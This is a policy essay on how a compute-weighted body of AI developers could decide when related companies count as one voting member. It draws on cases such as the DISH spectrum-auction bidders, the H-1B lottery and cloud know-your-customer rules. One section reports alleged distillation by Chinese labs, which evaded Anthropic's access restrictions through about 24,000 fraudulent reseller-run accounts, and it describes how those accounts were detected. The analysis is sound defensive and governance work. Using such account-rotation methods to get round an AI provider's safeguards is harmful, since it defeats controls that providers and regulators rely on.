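In March 2026 the coding company Cursor confirmed that its Composer 2 model started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) by the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users had spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor said that the original model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, also starts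 from Kimi K2.5's weights.

Suppose D and E each run a fine-tuned copy of the same open-weight model. A fingerprint might well match the two copies, but D and E should normally count as two members, because they have different owners and neither can tell the other how to vote. The model's original developer can't tell them how to vote either, because it can't take back weights that are already on their machines. By contrast, A's five subsidiaries would still count as one member even if each ran a completely different model.

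The body could reasonably treat D and E as one for some purposes while leaving both companies their votes. Their models may have the same hidden flaws, so an inspector who finds a dangerous fault in D's model should check E's as well, and the body could test the two together. If both companies asked their models how to vote, they might make the same mistakes without any agreement between them, so the body could ask members to disclose which models advise them. But human directors who went to the same university or read the same newspaper may also think alike, and nobody would take away one of their votes for that.

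The shared model does matter for measuring compute if votes depend on training. Suppose the original developer used 10 units and D and E each added 30, roughly Cursor's proportions. If D and E each reported all the compute used to train their models, including the original developer's, they would claim 80 units between them, although only 70 were used. The developer's own claim would bring the total to 90. The body should credit D and E with 30 each and the original developer with 10.

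The answer could also change if D and E used a model on A's servers, rather than their own copies, to decide how to vote. A could alter the model before a vote or threaten to cut off their access, which would give it some influence over 60 of the 100 votes, including its own. A fingerprint could not show whether the model ran on A's servers or on D's and E's own machines.

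## How organisations have split themselves to gain votes, licences and access

Real companies have used arrangements similar to those of the hypothetical Company A and its subsidiaries in a US spectrum auction, a visa lottery, a standards vote and the market for AI models. Much of what they did was legal. Some of the authorities' remedies worked much better than others, and the most successful would be hard to copy in a body made up of AI developers.

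### Two new companies in a spectrum auction

In 2014 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) offered 1,614 licences to use radio frequencies for mobile services. To help small businesses compete, it promised a 15% discount to bidders with revenues below $40 million a year and a 25% discount to those below $15 million. This gave large companies a reason to look small, much like a developer that splits to stay below a safety threshold. The FCC had anticipated this and counted the revenues of anyone who controlled a bidder, even if that control wasn't on paper.

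*SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes two companies, SNR and Northstar, that were formed 14 and 8 days before the application deadline. They had no revenue, officers or directors. DISH, a telecommunications company with annual revenues of $13 billion, indirectly owned 85% of each and financed about 98% of their winning bids. Together they won 702 licences for $13.3 billion and claimed discounts of $3.3 billion.

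Both companies disclosed their link with DISH when they applied, but described its stakes as non-controlling. After the auction, eight parties objected, including losing bidders and non-profit organisations. The FCC dismissed six of the objections because those parties had not taken part in the auction, and considered the other two.

To decide whether DISH was in control, the FCC relied mainly on six questions that it had used since 1963:

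- Who runs the company's daily operations?
- Who hires, supervises and dismisses its staff?
- Does the company have free use of its own facilities and equipment?
- Who pays its expenses?
- Who receives its revenues and profits?
- Who makes and carries out its policy decisions?

The contracts gave SNR and Northstar independence in general language, but the detailed terms took most of it away. The companies had authority over their staff, but they could not pay anyone more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission. They could replace DISH as their manager only by proving a serious breach in arbitration, or by giving a year's notice and repaying billions of dollars at a higher interest rate. They could borrow no more than $25 million from lenders other than DISH, which is very little for building a national network.

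The contracts also made it very likely that DISH would end up owning both companies. After five years, each company had one 30-day window to make DISH buy it out at a guaranteed profit. If it didn't sell, it would soon owe billions it had little chance of repaying. Five years was also how long a small business had to wait before it could sell itself to a large one without paying the FCC a penalty.

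The two companies' bidding supported the same conclusion. SNR had been the leading bidder for one licence since round 77, but it withdrew in round 238 and became liable for an $11 million payment. In the next round, Northstar took the lead with a bid $11 million lower than SNR's. An independent company would have had no reason to take a loss that benefited a competitor, but for DISH the loss and the gain cancelled out.

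In August 2015 the FCC ruled that DISH controlled both companies and refused the discounts. The companies paid full price for some of the licences and defaulted on the rest, which cost them $515.6 million in interim payments.

The dispute lasted another eleven years. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit agreed with the FCC that DISH controlled the companies, but found that the FCC had not warned them that they would get no chance to fix their contracts. They revised the contracts, the FCC again found DISH in control, and the court upheld that decision in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). By then, the FCC's authority to hold auctions had expired, so it did not resell the defaulted licences until June 2026.

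Under the FCC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), DISH's new owner, EchoStar, would owe more only if the licences sold for less than $2.92 billion. EchoStar bid in the new auction as Conundrum Wireless and, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon emerges as biggest winner in AWS-3 auction*, essentially kept bidding until the total reached that amount. In July the FCC (2026) confirmed that the settlement amount was zero, and the agency kept the $515.6 million.

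The control test saved the public $3.3 billion in discounts, but it was a weak deterrent. The FCC did not fine the companies for claiming the discount. The $515.6 million was charged for defaulting, and a bidder that could afford all its licences would have lost only the discount. Even if every failed attempt cost $515.6 million, a bidder with more than about a 14% chance of success could expect to gain by trying, before legal fees and interest.

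DISH had some reason to be optimistic, because it had copied many terms from earlier deals that the FCC's staff had approved without giving reasons. In those deals, two large companies, Cricket and Cingular, each owned 85% of a small bidder. The court thought those bidders had a more realistic chance of building their own networks than SNR and Northstar did. Cricket's partner, for example, needed to serve only the Chicago area and had ten years before its first loan payment, twice as long as SNR and Northstar had. But the court also accepted that there is no sharp line between close supervision and control, so companies have an incentive to get as close to control as they can.

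A month before its ruling on DISH, the FCC had tightened the rules for future auctions. *Updating Part 1 Competitive Bidding Rules* (2015) capped the total discount for each applicant and banned most joint bidding. It also limited companies under common control to one application between them, which prevented a large group from collecting a capped discount for each subsidiary.

The FCC made an exception for old partnerships between rural telephone companies, because one company often belonged to several. A partner could bid separately if it owned no more than 25% of the partnership, did not run its daily operations and took no part in its bidding. AI companies with stakes in each other might ask for a similar exception.

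### Several entries for the same person

US employers who want to hire foreign specialists on H-1B visas have to enter them in a lottery, because the number of visas is limited. Until 2024, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) drew from the registrations, so a person had one chance for every employer that registered them. The table combines figures from USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026) with later ones from USCIS and the law firm Ogletree Deakins:

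| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | Those for people with several entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 | 30% |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 (new rule) | 470,342 | About 47,000 | 10% |

In the 2024 lottery, USCIS selected about one registration in four. Somebody with four registrations therefore had roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one would be selected.

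Several entries for one person do not prove fraud, since two hospitals may both want to hire the same doctor. To punish cheating, USCIS would have had to show that particular employers had worked together. Since USCIS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) took effect that March, the agency has avoided this problem by drawing people instead of registrations, so each person has the same chance however many employers enter them. Kramer Levin's *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Announces FY 2026 H-1B Cap Registration Period* reports that employers may register a person under only one passport or travel document, which must be the one they would use to enter the country.

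Registrations fell by 38% in the first year, and the average number per person fell from 1.70 to 1.06. These figures imply that about 445,000 people entered the lottery in each year, so the new rule removed most of the extra entries without driving applicants away. USCIS gave the rule much of the credit for the fall in attempts to gain an unfair advantage.

### A vote decided by new members in Sweden

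In 2007 the International Organization for Standardization asked its member countries whether to adopt Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format, as an international standard. A working group at SIS, the Swedish standards institute, voted on Sweden's answer. Each company had one vote, and any company could join for a fee. Krantz's *Hijacked OOXML vote* gives the fee as 17,000 kronor, then about $2,500.

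BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reported that 23 extra members joined, some only the day before the vote. In The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007), an opponent of the format said that many of Microsoft's partners signed up at the start of the voting meeting. The vote was 25 in favour and 6 against, with 3 abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007).

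If all 23 newcomers voted in favour, the other members opposed the format by 6 to 2. Google had criticised the format and also joined late, so the actual split is less certain. At the quoted rate, 23 memberships would have cost about $57,500, a small sum for a company with Microsoft's interest in the result.

Several participants left the meeting in protest, and an email from a Microsoft employee to two partners soon became public. In *Open XML*, Microsoft admitted that the employee had asked the partners to take part and had mentioned marketing activities and extra support. The employee withdrew the message within hours, and Microsoft told SIS about it. Microsoft also said that it had openly encouraged partners to join, that IBM had been recruiting against the format, and that the rules allowed late joining.

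SIS annulled the vote, but for a different reason. Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid* (2007) reported that one participant had voted twice, which broke the rule of one vote per company. There was no time for a new vote before the international deadline, so Sweden abstained. A Swedish developer wrote on the blog daniel.haxx.se that this was for the best, because a new vote would only have started a race to register more members. The recruitment still affected the outcome, because Sweden would probably have voted no without the new members.

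The FCC's control test would not have helped much here, because most of the newcomers would probably have passed on all six questions. They were real companies with their own businesses, and many also worked with IBM.

A cut-off date for membership would have been more useful. Countries had six months to consider the format, so SIS could have limited the vote to companies that were already members when that period began. Microsoft or IBM could still have recruited partners earlier, but without knowing how many votes they needed.

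### Fake accounts and foreign subsidiaries in AI

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese developers of getting around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

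This averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might easily reach. The developers bought access from resellers, who spread requests across many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, and information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

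Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

In response, Anthropic improved its detection, shared technical information with other companies and tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which the resellers had abused most often. The problem seems to have continued. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused another Chinese company, Alibaba, of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, though some of this activity may predate the tighter checks.

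Chinese companies can also get access to American models without false accounts. The Atlantic Council cites a 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's military. However, the list restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing, and US export law did not stop American companies from selling AI services to the subsidiaries.

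Suppliers differ on whether such a subsidiary breaks their contracts. Google allows Chinese-owned customers in Singapore but forbids them from using its models for distillation. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its rules, and in June it suspended users connected with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic excludes such subsidiaries. A Chinese-owned Singapore company that buys openly from Google would therefore have to conceal its owner to buy from Anthropic.

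The Atlantic Council compares this with the spyware industry, where QuaDream, an Israeli company, set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports. It recommends tracking owners and senior staff as well as company names. The same approach would help against shell companies that buy AI chips for smugglers, because a seller that only checks names against a list of banned companies will miss a newly registered one.

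### Which remedies suit a body with a few dozen members?

| Case | What the rule counted | Was the manoeuvre allowed? | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum auction | Bidders, by revenue | Yes, but the bidders did not qualify for the discount | Test of control | No discount; the dispute ended after eleven years |
| Visa lottery | Registrations | Yes, unless employers colluded | Count people | Share of repeat entries fell from 54% to 10% |
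| Swedish standards vote | Member companies | Late joining was, voting twice was not | Annulment | Sweden abstained |
| Claude accounts | Accounts | No, according to Anthropic | Detection and stricter checks | A similar accusation four months later |
| Singapore subsidiaries | Companies, by name or location | Yes under US law; suppliers' terms differ | Some suppliers exclude or suspend them | Access depends on the supplier |

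A body that punished only false statements would miss much of this splitting. The FCC did not find that SNR and Northstar had lacked candour, although the 2026 settlement still allows the government to bring claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. The Singapore subsidiaries are real companies, as were the new members in Sweden. The body's rules would have to state when separately registered companies count as one member, even if nobody has lied.

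The visa lottery had the clearest success. USCIS counted people by passport instead of counting registrations, which worked because employers can't create extra people. It did not have to investigate anyone's motives. A body governing frontier AI could not rely on company numbers in the same way, because a developer can get as many as it wants. The body could instead count countries or give votes in strict proportion to compute.

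A body that allocated computing time by raffle could allow each research project only one entry, so five subsidiaries would gain nothing by entering the same project. But a developer could easily rewrite one project as five.

Testing who controls each applicant suits a small body well. The FCC needed about seven months after the auction to rule on two companies, and a body with 30 members could examine every applicant's contracts. It would have to do so before giving the applicant any votes. The FCC could wait until after the auction because it could still refuse to pay the discount. But if A's subsidiaries voted for eleven years while lawyers argued about their status, nobody could undo the release of the models they had approved.

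During a dispute, the body could treat the companies as one member. Under a linear rule they would keep all the votes from their chips, but they could not avoid a cap or collect several minimum grants. A company would therefore lose little if a rival wrongly accused it.

The body should also decide in advance whether applicants may revise their contracts after failing the test. The FCC argued that a right to renegotiate would give bidders little reason to follow the rules from the start. The court replied that the FCC was free to refuse renegotiation, but had to say so clearly beforehand. A sensible compromise would allow changes before admission and none after a member has voted.

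Outsiders should also be able to submit evidence. The FCC dismissed most of the objections because the objectors had not bid. If a body of five companies applied the same rule, the only parties allowed to object might be A's competitors and business partners.

**Delaying new members' votes.** None of the authorities used a waiting period, but a small body could easily adopt one. New members could speak at once but vote only on proposals published after they joined. This would have stopped the late recruitment in Sweden. It might also have stopped SNR and Northstar, which were formed more than three months after the FCC announced the auction, but it would have excluded genuine new businesses too. A developer could avoid the delay by registering spare subsidiaries years in advance, so the body would still need to check who controls each member.

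**Looking for coordinated behaviour.** Anthropic had millions of exchanges to compare, but a small body might hold only twenty votes a year, and two members could easily agree on all twenty for good reasons. A single decision can be more revealing if it harms the company that makes it, as SNR's withdrawn bid did. If D voted to give C part of its own chip allocation and got nothing visible in return, the body would have good reason to ask who owned them both.

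## How to decide which companies count as one member

Suppose the body learns that the same investor owns 40% of C and 40% of D. Under a linear rule this wouldn't affect their votes, but a cap, a veto, a minimum grant or a safety threshold can work only if the founders have decided in advance which companies count as one member.

### Five signs of control

Under the simplest test, two companies count as one if the first owns at least a stated percentage of the second's shares. But some shares carry more votes than others. If a founder has 10% of the shares, each with ten votes, and all other shares have one vote each, the founder has 53% of the votes.

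A test of voting rights would catch that founder, because it counts votes at shareholders' meetings instead of shares. It would miss an investor with 30% of the votes and an agreement that lets it name four of the seven directors. Directors choose the chief executive and decide how the company votes in the body, so the power to appoint most of them can give an investor more control than a majority of shares.

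A company may also have a contractual veto over another company without appointing anyone to it. A lender might insist on approving every large loan and high salary, as DISH did with its two bidders in the spectrum auction. Some vetoes are harmless, such as the one minority investors often get over a sale of the company, which protects their money without letting them run the business. A veto over the budget, the choice of chief executive or how the company votes in the body is much more worrying.

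Checking for veto clauses would not reveal economic dependence, where one company needs another's money, customers or chips so badly that it can't risk a quarrel. A test of dependence would group C with A if C rented all its chips from A, but it would miss two profitable companies that belong to the same person and never trade with each other. Used alone, it would also group most developers that rent from the big cloud companies with their providers.

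### A chain of two stakes

Owners often hold companies through other companies. Suppose A owns 60% of X, and X owns 50% of Y. If Y pays out $100 million in profits, X gets $50 million, and A's 60% of that is $30 million. Multiplying the two stakes gives the same 30%, which is a good measure of how much A gains when Y does well.

If A owns 60% of X and X owns 50% of Y, A's indirect stake in Y is 30%, which is a poor measure of A's influence. A can normally choose X's directors, who cast all of X's votes in Y, so A directs 50% of the votes in Y. The gap between stake and influence grows with the length of the chain. A company at the top of four links of 51% each has a majority at every step but receives only about 7% of the profits at the bottom.

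Whether A and Y count as one member depends on the threshold and on the method:

| Threshold | Multiplying the stakes | Following control link by link |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25% | One member | One member |
| At least 50% | Separate | One member |
| More than 50% | Separate | Separate |

The last two rows differ by a single share, and real rules use both versions. The California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Regulation 18438.5* (2023), which adds up political contributions from related companies, requires a parent to hold more than 50% of the voting power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), a US export-control regulation usually called the Affiliates Rule, uses 50% or more.

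The Affiliates Rule also follows ownership link by link. In its example, two companies on a list of restricted buyers own 35% and 15% of a third company. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the third company is restricted too. If the third company owns half of a fourth, the fourth is also restricted. Multiplying the stakes along the chain would give the two listed companies only 25% of the fourth.

Adding the stakes makes sense for export controls, because neither owner may buy the goods freely. In a voting body, stakes of 35% for B and 15% for D would not show that either controls the company. The founders should add stakes together only when the same party controls the owners, such as when two of A's subsidiaries own 20% and 35% of the same firm.

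Following control is the better method for allocating votes, but it needs a high threshold. Suppose A owns 25% of one company, which owns 25% of a second, which owns 25% of a third. A 25% threshold would count all four as one member, even though less than 2% of the third company's profits would reach A, and A might never have won a vote at the first company.

### How a 49% stake defeats a bright line

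Suppose A owns 49% of Y directly, passive investment funds own the rest, and a contract lets A veto Y's budget and its choice of chief executive. Under either version of the 50% test, A and Y count as separate. But if the holders of only 80% of the shares vote, A has 61% of the votes cast, and A keeps its vetoes even when everyone votes. A 25% threshold would catch this stake, but A could then cut its holding to 24% and negotiate a stronger contract.

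The export-control agency accepts this gap. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, the rule doesn't cover companies that a listed buyer controls but owns less than half of. Shared directors or a large minority stake are only a "red flag", which obliges the seller to investigate. A separate prohibition applies if the seller has reason to know that the customer is a front for a listed company.

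A fixed ownership threshold is still useful because anyone with reliable ownership records can apply it, and companies know in advance how they will count. A test of control requires someone to read and judge contracts, and companies will dispute the judgement. California's political-contributions regulation combines the two approaches. Companies that fall short of its 50% threshold still count as related if one has a controlling interest in the other, or if they share management and control. To decide whether they share management and control, officials consider whether the same people own and manage both companies, whether the companies mix their funds, and whether they share offices or employees. A compute-weighted body could easily adapt this list by adding shared chips and data centres.

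### What existing rules count

Rules closer to AI define related companies in quite different ways:

| Rule or register | What links a company to another party | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US customer checks by cloud providers | Ownership of at least 25%, or substantial control | Proposed in 2024 |
| US Affiliates Rule | Ownership of at least 50% by listed parties, directly or indirectly | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
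| US rule on remote access to AI chips | Location of the company's or its ultimate parent's headquarters | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Affiliation, which adds the companies' revenues together | In force |
| Legal entity identifiers | A parent that includes the company in its consolidated accounts | In use |

The proposed cloud rule would require US providers to identify the beneficial owners of foreign customers that train large AI models. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the register names someone else. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the proposal covers anyone with at least 25% of the ownership or with substantial control, so a 49% stake would count even without a veto. Customers would also have to report changes in ownership, and the provider would then have to reassess the risk. A compute-weighted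 body would need the same rules, since A could buy an independent company a month after it joined.

A company can have four owners with 25% each. The test works for a cloud provider, which needs a list of people to investigate, but the body can't use it to decide which of the four, if any, should share a cap with the company.

**The Affiliates Rule.** Before September 2025, US restrictions on a listed company did not extend to a legally separate subsidiary unless officials listed the subsidiary too. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that listed companies could create new firms faster than it could list them. Kharon, which sells screening services, had estimated that a 50% rule would immediately cover thousands of subsidiaries, few of which were on any government's screening list.

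The rule applied for only about six weeks before the government suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. For now, a listed company can again buy through a legally separate subsidiary, although the older ban on dealing with fronts still applies.

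**The remote-access rule.** US law already required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) therefore advises exporters to trace customers' beneficial owners. But companies covered by the licence requirement could still rent chips located in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 official opinion that providing cloud computing was not subject to export controls.

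The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap by also applying the headquarters test to large cloud customers. Providers have to check who directly or indirectly owns and controls these customers, so a Chinese company that rents an office in Singapore still counts as Chinese. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) had recommended customer checks that exclude particular listed companies instead of whole countries.

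Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's rated speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Data centres that share work and data as one system count together, so an operator can't get below the threshold just by spreading chips across several linked buildings. A compute-weighted body could use the same method for its safety thresholds.

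The headquarters test is less useful for deciding which companies are separate members. It treats two rival developers in Beijing alike, but a shared location doesn't give either one control over the other's vote.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest duties fall on developers whose revenues, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. If A moved its research into a new subsidiary with no customers, A's revenue would still count toward that threshold. Wilson Sonsini notes that smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports and protect whistleblowers, so even a split that got under the threshold would not avoid every duty.

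Splitting a company also gains it nothing under the compute threshold, because the threshold applies to each model. Three models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each are below the threshold whether one company trained them or three did.

California statutes often define affiliates by control, without a percentage. For example, *Financial Code section 1470*, a banking provision published on Public.Law, covers anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another party, directly or through intermediaries. "Common control" covers subsidiaries of the same parent, which may own no shares in each other. A control test is harder to evade than a percentage threshold but leaves more room for legal dispute.

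Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objects that the law counts revenue from the whole company, including parts that have nothing to do with AI. A compute-weighted body would have less of this problem if it added up only chips.

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that financial regulators use to tell companies apart. Companies that register for one are also supposed to report their direct and ultimate parents, meaning the companies that include them in consolidated accounts. If the body required every applicant to have an LEI, it could find most openly declared subsidiaries within minutes. It would not detect that one person directly owns two applicants, because the register records parent companies and not individuals. It would also miss most minority stakes, and companies can withhold a parent's name for certain reasons.

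### A laboratory and its cloud supplier

Suppose B is a cloud company that owns 30% of D and rents D all 12 of its units. A 25% ownership test would count B and D as one member with 37 units, while a 50% test would count them as two. It is better to ask what B could do to D if D voted against it. B could do little if it names one in seven of D's directors and the lease has five years left. But if B can end the lease with a month's notice, D is much less free to vote against it.

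Instead of merging them in the second case, the body could count D separately on the condition that its lease has a longer notice period, which would remove B's threat. D might have to pay more for such a lease, but its supply of chips would be more secure.

A developer may have several suppliers that are also shareholders, as Anthropic does with Amazon and Google. The rule should not treat these suppliers as linked to each other just because each is linked to the developer. If A and B each owned 25% of D, and the body merged D with both, all three would become a single member with 77 of the 100 votes, even if A and B were competitors.

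### A state with several stakes

Suppose a government's investment fund owns 20% of C, 30% of D and 55% of E. A 50% test links only E to the fund. A 25% test also links D, so the fund's group has 20 units. C remains separate under both tests, although the government may be able to veto certain of C's decisions through a special "golden share".

Governments can also pressure companies they don't own, through licences, taxes and contracts. That alone shouldn't make a country's developers one member. Otherwise, OpenAI and Anthropic would count as one because both are subject to US law. The body should group companies only where a state can choose their directors or direct their votes, and it should ask members to disclose any official instruction about a particular vote. If the founders expect such instructions to be routine, it would be better to give the votes to countries instead.

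### A joint venture

C and D each own half of a new company, J, which has 10 units. Neither can control J alone, but each can block its decisions. If J joined a body with one vote per member, C and D together would go from two of five votes to three of six.

Under a linear rule, the body could credit each parent with 5 of J's 10 units and give J no votes of its own. If one parent runs J's daily business and appoints its managers, all 10 should go to that parent. For safety duties, the body could count all 10 units towards each parent's threshold, because shared ownership doesn't make a dangerous model safer. The Affiliates Rule similarly subjects a company with several listed owners to the toughest restrictions that apply to any of them.

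### A company spun off before a vote

Suppose the body caps each member at 30 votes. A month before an important vote, A moves 15 of its 40 units into a new company, S, and gives the shares in S to A's own shareholders. A and S now have 40 votes between them instead of 30, and A owns no shares in S.

A test of common control would still catch this if one founder had most of the votes in both companies. If thousands of people own the shares, perhaps nobody controls both on paper. But S's directors may have worked for A until last month, and S may still run A's models in A's buildings.

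The body could treat both companies as one member for the first year after they separate, unless S showed sooner that it had its own directors, funding and technology. This would delay recognition of some genuine separations, perhaps including one that a court had ordered to weaken A. If A had a right to buy S back, that would be better evidence that the two still acted together than the date of separation alone, because S's managers would expect to work for A again.

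### Merge, count in part or disclose?

When companies have a real but limited connection, the body can merge them fully, count part of one company's compute against the other's cap, or just publish the link. Suppose B owns 40% of C, and the cap is again 30 votes:

| Response | Units that count against B's cap | Votes of B and C together |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | 25 | 40 |
| Partial grouping, by share owned | 31 | 39 |
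| Full grouping | 40 | 30 |

Partial grouping has no sudden jump at 50% ownership, so B gains little by selling a few shares to get below that level. But it measures B's share of C's profits rather than B's control over C. Counting 40% of C's compute toward B is too lenient if a contract lets B direct all of C's votes, and too strict if C makes its own decisions.

Disclosure does the least harm when it is wrong, and other members can draw their own conclusions if B and C always vote alike. But disclosure can't enforce a cap, and members may not act on a link they all know about.

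Full grouping does the most harm when the companies are actually independent. If B and C shared the 30 votes in proportion to compute, C would fall from 15 votes to 11.25 because of a minority shareholder's chips. Small laboratories might turn down investment to avoid this. If the body let B cast all 30 votes, it would give B the control over C that the rule is meant to prevent. Companies that share a cap should therefore each cast their own share of the votes.

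How sure the body needs to be of control before it counts two companies as one member depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If missing a real case of control does three times as much harm as wrongly merging two companies, the body should merge them whenever it thinks the chance of control is above one in four. The ratio may be much higher for the release of a dangerous model, which nobody can undo, and below one for a vote on next year's budget. So the same two companies could reasonably count as one member for safety thresholds and as two for routine votes.

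A workable rule might treat two companies as one member when one has most of the other's votes or can appoint most of its directors. It would presume that companies share a cap if they are linked by a stake of 25% to 50%, a veto over important decisions or dependence on one supplier, but they could rebut this with evidence. Smaller links would only require disclosure. An applicant that couldn't show who owned it would not count as a separate member. Similarly, under the Affiliates Rule, a seller that knows a listed company has a stake in its customer but can't find out how large the stake is must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception.

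Wrongly merged companies would also need a way to appeal. Under the Affiliates Rule, a subsidiary can ask for an exclusion, but the government committee that decides must vote unanimously to change an existing entry. If the members of a compute-weighted body also had to decide appeals unanimously, a single competitor could keep C merged with B indefinitely. An independent panel with a fixed deadline would be safer.

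## How to find undeclared common control and make it unprofitable

A rule for grouping companies works only on links that the body knows about. If A secretly controls D, D's paperwork may look ordinary. The body therefore needs a way to search for hidden links, and penalties that make hiding a link more expensive than declaring it.

### A procedure for checking members

The body could check each member in this order:

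| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Members register and declare who controls them | Open subsidiaries and joint ventures | Lies |
| 2. Compute providers check their customers | Companies whose owners or funders differ from those they declared | Paid stand-ins, and members that own their chips |
| 3. The body compares claimed compute with provider and chip records | Invented chips and chips claimed twice | Genuine chips held through a secret subsidiary |
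| 4. The body searches for links between members | Shared owners, lenders, staff and payments | Links that leave no record |
| 5. Investigators examine suspicious pairs | Side contracts and instructions about votes | Spoken promises that nobody will admit to |
| 6. New members wait before voting | Companies set up for a particular vote | Companies set up years in advance |
| 7. The body penalises hidden control | Deters owners who would lose more than they gain | Owners with a very large gain at stake |
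| 8. An independent panel hears appeals | Mistaken findings | Damage done before the appeal ends |

Requiring a signed declaration at registration makes the later steps easier, even though a dishonest applicant can lie on it. Investigators then only have to show that D concealed a contract, loan or director that the form asked about, instead of arguing about whether A's influence over D amounts to control. The form should therefore ask for facts, such as who can appoint D's directors and who can cancel its lease, and leave the body to judge whether they amount to control.

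### What compute providers can check

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies check who their largest AI customers are. They borrowed the know-your-customer check from banking, as Microsoft had already suggested. They wanted the government to know who was developing the most powerful models and to close a gap in export controls.

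A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and convert them into operations. Warnings would go off as the customer approached a threshold, for example at 50% and 80%. The first threshold could be the compute used to train a model such as GPT-4. Before letting the customer cross it, the provider would have to establish:

- the company's legal form, registered address, directors and senior managers
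- the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of each beneficial owner
- what the customer wants the compute for, and whether anyone is subletting it

The provider would compare the answers with government registers, keep records of both accepted and refused customers, and report high-risk cases. If the source of a customer's money was unclear, the customer might have to explain where it came from or lose access.

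For a compute-weighted body, the ID numbers may be the most useful item, since two companies with different names and addresses could list the same person. The source of money also matters. If A pays D's cloud bills, D's provider will probably notice first.

Egan and Heim expected the burden to be small. An order near the threshold costs tens of millions of dollars, so the customer usually negotiates with a sales team anyway. They also expected most customers to be far below or well above the threshold. The provider would not need to look at anyone's code or data.

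However, a company that owns its data centres has no outside provider. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might keep similar records of their own use, but each company would then be checking itself. A could also pay a stranger to own D on paper, and D's provider would record the stranger's name. Egan and Heim expect people to keep hiding their identities because advanced AI is so valuable. They suggest that the government could investigate some customers itself and make spot checks, since there are so few of this size.

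Enforcing a reporting rule can also increase evasion, as it did in US banking. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the law that required banks to report large transactions, and few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people divided larger sums among several accounts or days.

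### What the US has adopted since 2023

The US has not adopted the general scheme. The cloud rule proposed in 2024 would cover only foreign customers. According to Crowell & Moring, it would also require foreign resellers to identify their customers and providers to report some large training runs. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

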